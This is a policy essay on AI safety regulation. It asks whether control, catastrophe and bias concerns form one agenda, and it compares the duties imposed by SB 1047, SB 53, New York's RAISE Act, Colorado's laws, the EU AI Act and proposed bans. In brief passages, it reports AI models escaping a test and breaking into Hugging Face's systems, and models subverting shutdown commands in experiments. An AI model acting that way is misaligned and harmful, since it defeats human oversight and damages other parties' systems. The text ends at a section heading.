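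Winter and Bullock's proposal also does little about irreversible harm. They decided against recommending wider emergency powers because a government could use them to punish its opponents, and they cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. That fear is reasonable, but reports and audits don't stop a release. They mention Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and say that releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal. Under their measures, an employee could have alerted an agency that understood the danger, but the company could still have released the model. They do favour rules that take effect when a specified trigger occurs, and such a rule could let the agency intervene. The legislature would still have to decide what evidence counts as the trigger and whether the agency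 or the developer must produce it.

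## Whether control, catastrophe and bias form one agenda

The case for requiring evidence of safety is much stronger for loss of control and catastrophe than for bias. Critics who say the AI safety movement bundles these worries could mean that it treats them as one kind of problem, that the same people work on them and the same donors fund that work, or that the same laws address them.

### What counts as AI safety

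*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, makes the best case for treating the concerns as one problem. It defines AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from building and using AI systems, which includes work on biased hiring programs, leaked medical records and engineered viruses. It also argues that problems usually studied separately often have the same causes. A language model writes both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. A technique for examining a model's internal workings might expose a prejudice as well as an intention to deceive.

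They are recommending a change, though, and much of their evidence shows how far the field is from making it. Many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but they often write as if only catastrophes counted. One group from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined its subject with an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", which roughly means catastrophic ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this habit keeps experts on bias out of political discussions and helps companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They want AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, which suggests that the movement has not yet merged the two.

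Even their broad definition omits some of what critics of automated decisions care about. It excludes research on who has the right to make decisions by algorithm, and most work on justice for people a system has already harmed. Suppose a bank's program assesses loan applicants as accurately and fairly as any clerk. A rejected applicant could still object that nobody can explain the refusal, and that isn't obviously a complaint about safety.

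Control, catastrophe and bias can also fall under one definition of safety without calling for the same rules, just as a restaurant's fire exits and refrigerators need different inspections. A system's past decisions can reveal bias, but they might give no warning of an attempt to escape human control, which could happen only once in a system that had behaved well until then. A developer could train a model to refuse every question about viruses and still sell a biased hiring program, because the program can discriminate without the employer asking it to.

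Häggström distinguishes AI ethics from AI safety but calls the difference mostly one of emphasis. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took a year's leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson had assumed the two terms meant more or less the same thing, then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks this is overstated but has some truth.

He would like the two camps to unite against the people who want AI to advance with as few restrictions as possible. But he has seen people propose every possible alliance among the three groups. At a public debate in June 2023, Melanie Mitchell, whom he counts as an AI ethicist, joined Yann LeCun in arguing against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark that AI did not threaten human existence. Émile Torres groups the safety camp with the enthusiasts for rapid progress.

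### The people and their rivalry

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate the two fields are. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 12 computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of these papers contained keywords from both fields, and the rest split almost evenly between safety and ethics. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If two groups of similar size collaborated at random, the figure would be about 50%.

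The 83.1% figure probably exaggerates the divide. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors tend to get the same label because they share at least one paper, whatever their other interests. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both subjects. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, but this is weak evidence that the connection is fragile, because the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. The small share of papers that combine the two subjects is better evidence of a divide, although quite a few researchers have some contact with both.

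These data cover scientists, but the critics are mainly worried about campaigners. Ben Landau-Taylor, who is hostile to both camps, describes a similar split among activists in his Palladium essay. People who feared human extinction first called their cause "AI safety". Factions with smaller concerns, such as misinformation and algorithmic bias, then adopted the name to borrow its intellectual authority, he writes. The original group switched to "AI alignment", lost that name in the same way and has not agreed on another. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "AI Notkilleveryoneism", hoping nobody could borrow it, but his allies didn't adopt it.

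Landau-Taylor adds that some people who fear extinction dismiss the other factions as Luddites, while others favour alliances of convenience. He is probably unfair to people who work on bias, some of whom have never wanted the name "AI safety". But his account explains why outsiders might see a single movement, since several groups were using one name. It also fits badly with the idea of a coordinated project, because members of such a project would have no reason to keep renaming themselves to avoid one another.

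The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause was meant to unite people with different concerns about AI, but it failed. It warned of machine-made propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and a footnote cited a well-known paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days, all four had published a statement attacking the letter. They said it hyped imaginary future minds and ignored the harm companies were already doing.

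Encode, the youth group that Anton Leicht holds up as a model, has worked on both bias and catastrophic risk. It began in 2020 by campaigning against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores, which critics said were racially biased. It later became one of the sponsors of SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. A critic could fairly point to this overlap, but Encode pursued the two concerns through separate campaigns about separate laws.

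### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Many people who work on bias regard the AI safety movement as a competitor. In June 2023 Nature's editors told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article about the public assessment of risk, recounts that they called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering". David Sacks used almost the same word against Anthropic two years later, but he was complaining about too much regulation, while Nature's editors wanted action on the risks they considered real.

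Häggström expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, considers superintelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination but also says that these "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting that part when they quoted Hinton.

One concern need not crowd out the other if total attention can grow. Häggström points out that alarm about extinction could make people take all of AI's effects more seriously. Suppose a committee of legislators spends ten hours a year on AI, half of them on bias. If fear of extinction raises the total to 20 hours and bias gets only a third, the time spent on bias still rises from five hours to almost seven. Häggström cites an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who looked at several measures of attention to AI ethics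 after the open letters of spring 2023 and found that attention had grown substantially by the end of the year. But the release of GPT-4 at about the same time as the letters could explain much of the growth.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but had no consistent effect on their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants rated those harms as more likely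 than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

One experiment by Hoes and Gilardi hinted that reading about extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and they found no such drop in their next and largest experiment.

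People who make the complaint are usually more worried about donors and governments than about ordinary readers, and an experiment with five headlines can't test that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions a version of the complaint in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. ChatGPT may instead have caused the investment, which then caused the worry about extinction. Companies also have reason to care about present harms because these can damage their brands.

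Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, still give a reason to expect a conflict over money. They argue that work on bias will always lose if donors weigh even a 1% chance of extinction as longtermists do. They note that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and conclude that the two outlooks remain "structurally at odds" as long as such calculations dominate. This is a sound criticism of donors who reason that way, but many people in the movement can make their case without appealing to future generations. Häggström, for example, now prefers to say simply that everyone alive today might be killed within years.

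The complaint remains unproven in budgets and legislatures, where it matters most. But even if it is unfounded, it is evidence against a joint campaign, because the people making it think the movement is taking money and attention from them.

### The order that joined them

The critics' best evidence is *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It begins by warning that irresponsible use of AI could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. Its section on equity and civil rights directed officials to issue guidance on programs that screen tenants and on hiring by federal contractors.

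Biden's officials deliberately combined these concerns. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris said that governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to the most vulnerable people. Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, called this smart politics in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), because a government needs a common idea to hold different interest groups together. But he wanted people who cared about present harms to resist that idea.

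Chen based this view on the history of American policing. President Truman's administration presented protection from white mobs as part of a right to safety. The political scientist Naomi Murakawa, whom Chen cites, argues that this turned a campaign for racial equality into a programme for modernising the police and helped lead to mass imprisonment. Chen feared that "AI safety" would similarly turn objections to surveillance and weak workers' rights into routine audits and reports. So at least one prominent advocate on the bias side thought that grouping bias with the other concerns under "AI safety" would harm his cause.

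The order's detailed requirements separated the concerns more than its opening suggests. Its reporting rule applied to models with the potential to evade human control, carry out powerful cyberattacks or help people make weapons of mass destruction. Bias was not among these criteria and had separate rules that other officials would apply. None of the rules required a developer to prove that a model was harmless before releasing it.

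The rule closest to what the critics describe covered the government's own use of AI. In March 2024 the White House budget office, acting on the order, told federal agencies to test and assess any AI system that could significantly affect people's safety or rights. By December, with some exceptions, agencies had to stop using systems that did not meet the requirements. This put the burden on the agency that wanted to use a system, and it covered physical danger and discrimination in one procedure. But the rule did not apply to private companies that released models to the public, and it mostly concerned things like medical equipment and power grids, with little bearing on loss of control.

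Putting everything in one order was probably a political disadvantage. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, saying it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". President Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. That ended the reporting duty on weapons and loss of control along with the sections on civil rights, although the complaint about left-wing ideas hardly applied to the reporting duty.

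### How governments took them apart

American states have mostly dealt with these concerns separately. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, covers catastrophic risk, which it defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A hiring program that rejected every woman would not meet that definition. Discrimination by automated hiring systems is covered by separate rules from California's civil rights regulator, which took effect on 1 October 2025.

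The British government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and AI helping people make weapons. One of the best-known institutions to come out of worries about catastrophe dropped the subject of bias but kept testing models. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the AI safety movement uses catastrophe as a pretext for rules about bias.

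On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it treats diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to both. One of its examples is an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. The order is a rule about bias in AI, though its supporters worry about a different bias from the one that concerned Biden's officials.

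On the same day, the White House published an AI policy plan that recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the government's guidance on AI risk. The plan also recommended that the government test frontier models for national security dangers. Trump's advisers evidently had no trouble rejecting the first set of concerns while accepting the second.

The government body responsible for those tests has had three names. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). *What AI's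 rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for all artificial intelligence, although some experts find it more aspirational than accurate. The latest change therefore has little to do with the dispute over bias.

The critics are right that two of the three concerns, loss of control and catastrophe, largely form one agenda. The same donors fund work on both, and a single definition in SB 53 covers models that help with weapons and models that evade their developers' control, much as Biden's reporting rule did. Combining the two concerns is not underhand, because both could kill many people and both depend on what the most capable models can do.

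Only some proposals and laws combine bias with control and catastrophe. Wasil and colleagues' affirmative safety proposal sets limits for discrimination as well as loss of control, which is the combination that critics describe. The European Union's AI Act also covers both, with separate chapters for risky uses such as hiring and for the most capable general-purpose models. Critics can fairly object to these combinations, but particular legislators and scholars chose them, and most of the researchers, campaigners and state laws keep bias separate.

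The right has also combined the two kinds of harm. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the budget office's rule on federal agencies' use of AI. The new version dropped the language about equity, but it still put effects on civil rights and safety in one category, "high-impact AI", and required agencies to test such systems before using them.

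## What laws and bills require of developers

Some supporters of AI safety have openly asked that developers show that their systems are safe before releasing them. Companies can ignore such requests, so the critics' complaint matters most if legislators have made this a legal requirement. Most of the laws and bills require less than this, and a few require more.

### From a published plan to a ban

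Legislators can choose among at least seven duties, listed here from the lightest to the heaviest. One law often combines several of them.

| Duty | What someone has to show | To whom | When | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | The developer shows that it has a plan and follows it | The public or an agency | By the time of release | The developer may release |
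| Report incidents | The developer describes what went wrong | An agency | Within hours or days | The developer may carry on |
| Take reasonable care | An opponent shows that the developer was careless | A court | Usually after harm | The developer wins |
| Pass an outside audit | The developer shows that it kept to its duties | An independent auditor | Yearly, or before release | It depends on whether release needs the auditor's certificate |
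| Pass a conformity assessment | The developer shows that the product meets listed requirements | Itself or an approved testing body | Before sale | The developer may not sell |
| Obtain a licence | The developer shows that it meets an authority's standard | The authority | Before training or release | The developer may not proceed |
| Obey a ban | No evidence is enough | Nobody | Never | The developer may not proceed |

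Conformity assessments and stricter requirements count as strong precaution because a developer that lacks evidence must keep its product off the market. An audit has the same effect only if the developer needs a certificate before release.

Reasonable care, an old standard from accident law, is the care a sensible person would have taken in the same situation. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand reduced it to a comparison in which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. The same comparison decides whether a test is worth its delay. A company that took every precaution worth its cost has met the standard, even if it can't say how safe its model is.

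### How SB 1047 changed

California's SB 1047 is the best test of the critics' claim, because its standard of proof changed repeatedly in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill that February. It covered only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or models of similar ability. It addressed only extreme harms and did not cover bias. The harms it listed were mass casualties from weapons such as engineered viruses, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, similar damage by a model acting on its own, and threats of comparable severity.

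The 8 April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The developer could do so only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, even after later modification. It then had to certify its reasons to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury.

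This version came closest to demanding proof of harmlessness, and the developer had to supply that proof before the model existed. But a developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, provided it guarded the model against theft, was able to shut it down, followed official guidance and wrote a safety protocol. It could also release the model if it put reasonable safeguards in place and no "unreasonable risk" of a critical harm remained. The determination therefore worked as an exemption from these duties. A model could also qualify for the exemption if it would be no more capable than one that plainly lacked dangerous abilities.

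Wiener soon made the exemption optional. The 16 April text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), replaced "require" with "authorize" and changed the determination to a "limited duty exemption". Developers still had to rule out the possibility of a hazardous capability to claim the exemption.

Amendments on 5 June changed that standard, requiring a developer claiming the exemption to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended that day, adds that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Accountants use the same phrase for high but not absolute confidence that a company's accounts contain no serious error. The amendments also limited the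 bill to models whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing power.

Two weeks later a committee of the State Assembly proposed removing the exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained of a catch-22, in which developers had to assess a model before training it but could not assess it until they had trained it. In fact, the bill let developers without the exemption train a model under its other duties. But the committee agreed that assessing a model before it existed was confusing, and it saw little reason to exempt some of the largest models from a bill about the dangers of large models.

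The same committee proposed the heaviest duty in the bill's history. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), denies that this was a "state-sponsored licensing regime". The state would not have issued the certificates, but it would have accredited the private auditors whose prior approval developers needed.

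The final bill, which the legislature passed at the end of August, dropped the certificate. An auditor would have checked each developer once a year, but release would not have depended on the result. The bill also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers cannot foresee every harm.

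The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still required developers, before releasing a model, to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm and to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. They could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such a harm, and they had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. But they had up to 30 days after release to submit a statement of compliance, so no official would have examined the evidence before release.

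An Attorney General who thought the developer had broken the law would have had to sue, and in a civil case the side that sues normally has to prove its claim. The fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. These fines would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

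Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) goes further and says that the Attorney General could not sue at all before that point. But the bill lists court orders as a separate remedy without the same condition, and the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explains that a judge could have ordered a developer to reduce an unreasonable risk before anyone came to harm.

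A company's tests might not settle whether its model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Under the April wording, that company could not have claimed the exemption, because it could not rule out the possibility. Under the early June wording, it probably could not have claimed the exemption either, though a stronger set of tests might have been enough. Under both versions, it could still have released the model with safeguards if the remaining risk was not unreasonable. The August wording had no exemption. The company would have judged the risk itself, and the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that its judgment was wrong.

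The final bill also avoided a weakness of ordinary liability, which can leave a company better off if it doesn't check for dangers. The bill would have required developers to assess their models, so a developer that ran no tests would have broken the law even if its model wasn't dangerous.

### The fight over the word "prove"

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, campaigned against the bill, saying that developers would have to prove their models safe. The journalist Garrison Lovely calls that claim false in *Lies and deception*. Brookings found that other opponents made similar claims, including that developers would have to guarantee that "every possible use" of a model was harmless. A group of Caltech researchers correctly called that much confidence "virtually impossible", but when they wrote, the bill already said that reasonable assurance did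 not mean full certainty. After the August amendments, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in his *Guide to SB 1047* that nobody would ever have to "prove" anything.

Mowshowitz is right about who would have had the burden of proof in court, but he is less convincing about the practical effect, since a cautious company would have collected evidence before release in case it had to defend itself later. Brookings also points out that people can strip the safeguards from an open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have decided that publishing the weights of a dangerous model was careless no matter how well the developer had tested it, and fear of such a verdict could have kept some open models off the market.

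Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a more careful case in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. It objected that executives would have to describe their models' risks under penalty of perjury, although nobody had agreed how to measure those risks. The firm argued that executives would follow their lawyers' advice and list every danger they could think of, and that the lists would tell the public very little. Wiener removed the penalty of perjury two weeks later. According to Brookings, the penalty would have applied only to people who knowingly lied.

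The letter also claimed that the bill would cover small companies that fine-tune, or further train, someone else's model. The version then before the legislature had no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but it set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That much computing would cost about $30 million if 10^26 operations cost $100 million, and few small companies spend that much. The worry was reasonable for later years because computing gets cheaper, and the August amendments added a minimum cost of $10 million.

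Democrats on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, as well as investors and people on the right, opposed the bill. In one letter, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) warned that companies might withhold models from California, as Meta had withheld some from Europe because of its "precautionary rules". In another, they said that the tests and standards needed to carry out the bill were underdeveloped, so there was too little evidence for such a restrictive law. This objection is stronger against a requirement of reasonable assurance than against one of reasonable care, because a court judging reasonable care can compare a developer's tests with the best that other companies were using at the time, even if all of them were crude.

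Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic had asked for the limits on enforcement before harm occurs, Brookings reports. It then told the governor in a letter that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Anthropic, which David Sacks later accused of capturing regulators, had therefore pressed for a lighter bill, and the change would have benefited its competitors too.

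Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, not to the burden of proof. He argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. Like Milton Mueller, he wanted the law to consider where people use a system, and he complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. But he also took a weak precautionary position, agreeing with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

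### What the states enacted instead

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. It requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents. Fines can reach $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025). An earlier version would have required yearly independent audits, according to LegiPlex, but the enacted law does not.

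SB 53 doesn't set a limit on risk. If a company's tests gave alarming results, it could report them and still release the model if its own framework allowed it. But a company can be fined for breaking its framework, so a promise not to release a model above a certain level of risk becomes enforceable once the company publishes it. The drawback is that a company can avoid fines by promising less.

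New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have forbidden large developers to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it. She complained that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Caitlin Andrews attributes the changes partly to pressure from the technology industry in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

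Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file disclosures, publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents, according to Davis Polk (2026). These duties closely resemble California's and apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services power to write further rules, so the duties could increase without another legislative vote.

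Colorado retreated furthest, replacing its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. The 2024 law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Users such as employers and lenders would also have had to run risk management programmes and assess each system's impact every year. Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, and on 27 April 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace (2026), *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May (Morrison Foerster (2026)).

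Colorado's new law drops the risk programmes and yearly assessments, which Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, count among the old law's most burdensome requirements. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), a company must disclose that it uses such a tool, explain unfavourable decisions, let people correct wrong data and offer meaningful human review. The law gives a rejected job applicant these rights without requiring anyone to show in advance that the tool is fair. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

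### Europe's two sets of duties

The European Union's AI Act requires evidence before sale for particular uses of AI. It classes systems as high-risk if, for example, they select job applicants, assess borrowers, mark exams or control the safety of a medical device. Before selling such a system, the provider must check it against requirements on data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security, a process called a conformity assessment. The provider must also reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable" and sign a declaration that the system complies. It must demonstrate compliance if a national authority later asks.

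That reverses the burden of proof, though the standard is well short of proving a system harmless. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and lending, providers assess their own systems, which makes the requirement less strict than it sounds. They need an assessment by an approved outside body mainly for some systems that identify people from their bodies or faces, and for products such as medical devices that already needed one.

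These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and in May 2026 EU institutions reached a political agreement on a delay. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites that agreement as one sign of the mounting concern about overregulation that led Colorado to rewrite its own law.

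The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately and more lightly. Since August 2025 their providers have had to keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the law presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test them, assess and reduce risks to society as a whole, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They don't need approval to release a model. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines, but it has to find grounds first.

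A voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025 goes further. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable, and to report their reasoning to the Commission. This resembles the affirmative safety proposal, except that each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk. Meta refused to sign and can comply with the law in other ways.

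So the EU places its heaviest burden of proof on systems that might treat people unfairly or fail in a dangerous product, and a lighter one on models that might cause a catastrophe. A movement mainly worried about losing control of AI would probably not have arranged the duties this way.

### The exemption for research

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. The exemption lets laboratories experiment without completing the paperwork for a product. But a frontier model can do damage while its developer is testing it, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A company in that position can argue that the Act did not cover the incident because it had not released the model.

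The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and its preamble refers to the model's entire life cycle. A company must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for extra duties, which can happen during training. These provisions would make little sense if no duty began before release. A company's duties for a model it has already released also continue while it runs new tests.

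The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. It defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data about it. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well, even though an agent that enters another company's servers has reached the real world.

For a model that nobody outside the company has used, the exemption's plain wording seems to favour the developer. If courts agree, the Act would regulate the release of a model but not the testing that is supposed to show whether release is safe. SB 1047 would have avoided this gap because its duties on security and shutdown began before training. SB 53 partly avoids it by requiring large developers to summarise for the state the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

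### Licences and bans

Licensing looked more likely in 2023 than it does now. On 16 May that year, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then the leading AI company, proposed a system of prior approval to a US Senate subcommittee. He said a new agency should license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent experts to check the results.

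In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework along similar lines. An independent body would license the developers of advanced general-purpose models, and of systems for risky uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing before release and reporting incidents. The framework did not specify how safe a model had to be, so the licensing body would have decided later how much developers had to prove.

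Congress enacted neither proposal, and Altman changed his mind. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. By November 2026 he was again calling for safeguards before each increase in AI's intelligence, this time through agreement among companies.

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. The ban would remain in place whatever the evidence, unlike the one proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which set conditions for lifting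 it.

The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had written rules and set up a review process for models. Only the government could end the pause, whatever a developer could show. Once the regulator was ready, developers would presumably have to submit their models for review. This part of the bill comes closest to the critics' description of the whole movement.

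Reason magazine objected in November 2026 that the ban would make criminals of people who build today's AI. The official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives this objection some support. It defines superintelligence as including systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or a leading expert, or how many tasks make a broad range. Existing models outperform most adults at many kinds of written work. Gizmodo reports that the ban would also cover systems able to subvert shutdown commands, which some models had already done in experiments.

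Drafters could answer Reason's objection by specifying the tasks and the level of skill in the definition of superintelligence. But the pause would halt advanced AI development regardless of the definition.

Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. The bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI, but it would not stop a company from releasing a model that it could train in existing data centres.

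### How many demand proof before release

The table shows each set of rules as of early December 2026, and SB 1047 in its final form. It omits Executive Order 14409, which concerns the US government's own review of models.

| Rules | Status | Main duties | Proof of safety before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enacted and not repealed** | | | |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | No |
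| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to start January 2027; under challenge in court | Disclose and explain automated decisions; offer human review | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Enacted 2024; delay agreed May 2026 | Pass a conformity assessment | Yes, usually by self-assessment |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Keep documents; for the most capable models, test, reduce risks and report incidents | No |
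| **Vetoed, repealed or only proposed** | | | |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Take reasonable care; have a yearly audit; no release at unreasonable risk | No |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Repealed May 2026 before taking effect | Take reasonable care against discrimination; assess impacts | No |
| Altman's proposal | Made May 2023; not enacted | Obtain a licence; pass safety tests | Yes |
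| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework | Published September 2023; not enacted | Obtain a licence | Yes, to a standard left open |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced September 2026; not enacted | Obey a ban and a pause; then submit models for review | Yes after the pause; no proof suffices for superintelligence |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Introduced March 2026; not enacted | Build no new data centres | No |

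One of the five enacted sets of rules requires evidence of safety before release, for particular uses such as hiring and medical devices. Legislators or executives proposed six other sets without lasting success, and three of those would require such evidence for frontier models. None of the eleven requires a developer to prove that a system is literally harmless before releasing it.

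## The US government's review of models before release in 2026

None of the enacted laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Yet in the summer of 2026, without any new law, the US government forced Anthropic to take its newest models off the market for almost three weeks. It also asked OpenAI to delay the general release of a model, which OpenAI did for twelve days. President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, and his officials had described AI safety as a pretext for control. His administration's actions therefore suggest that prior approval is not pursued only by believers in AI safety.

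### From Mythos to the June order

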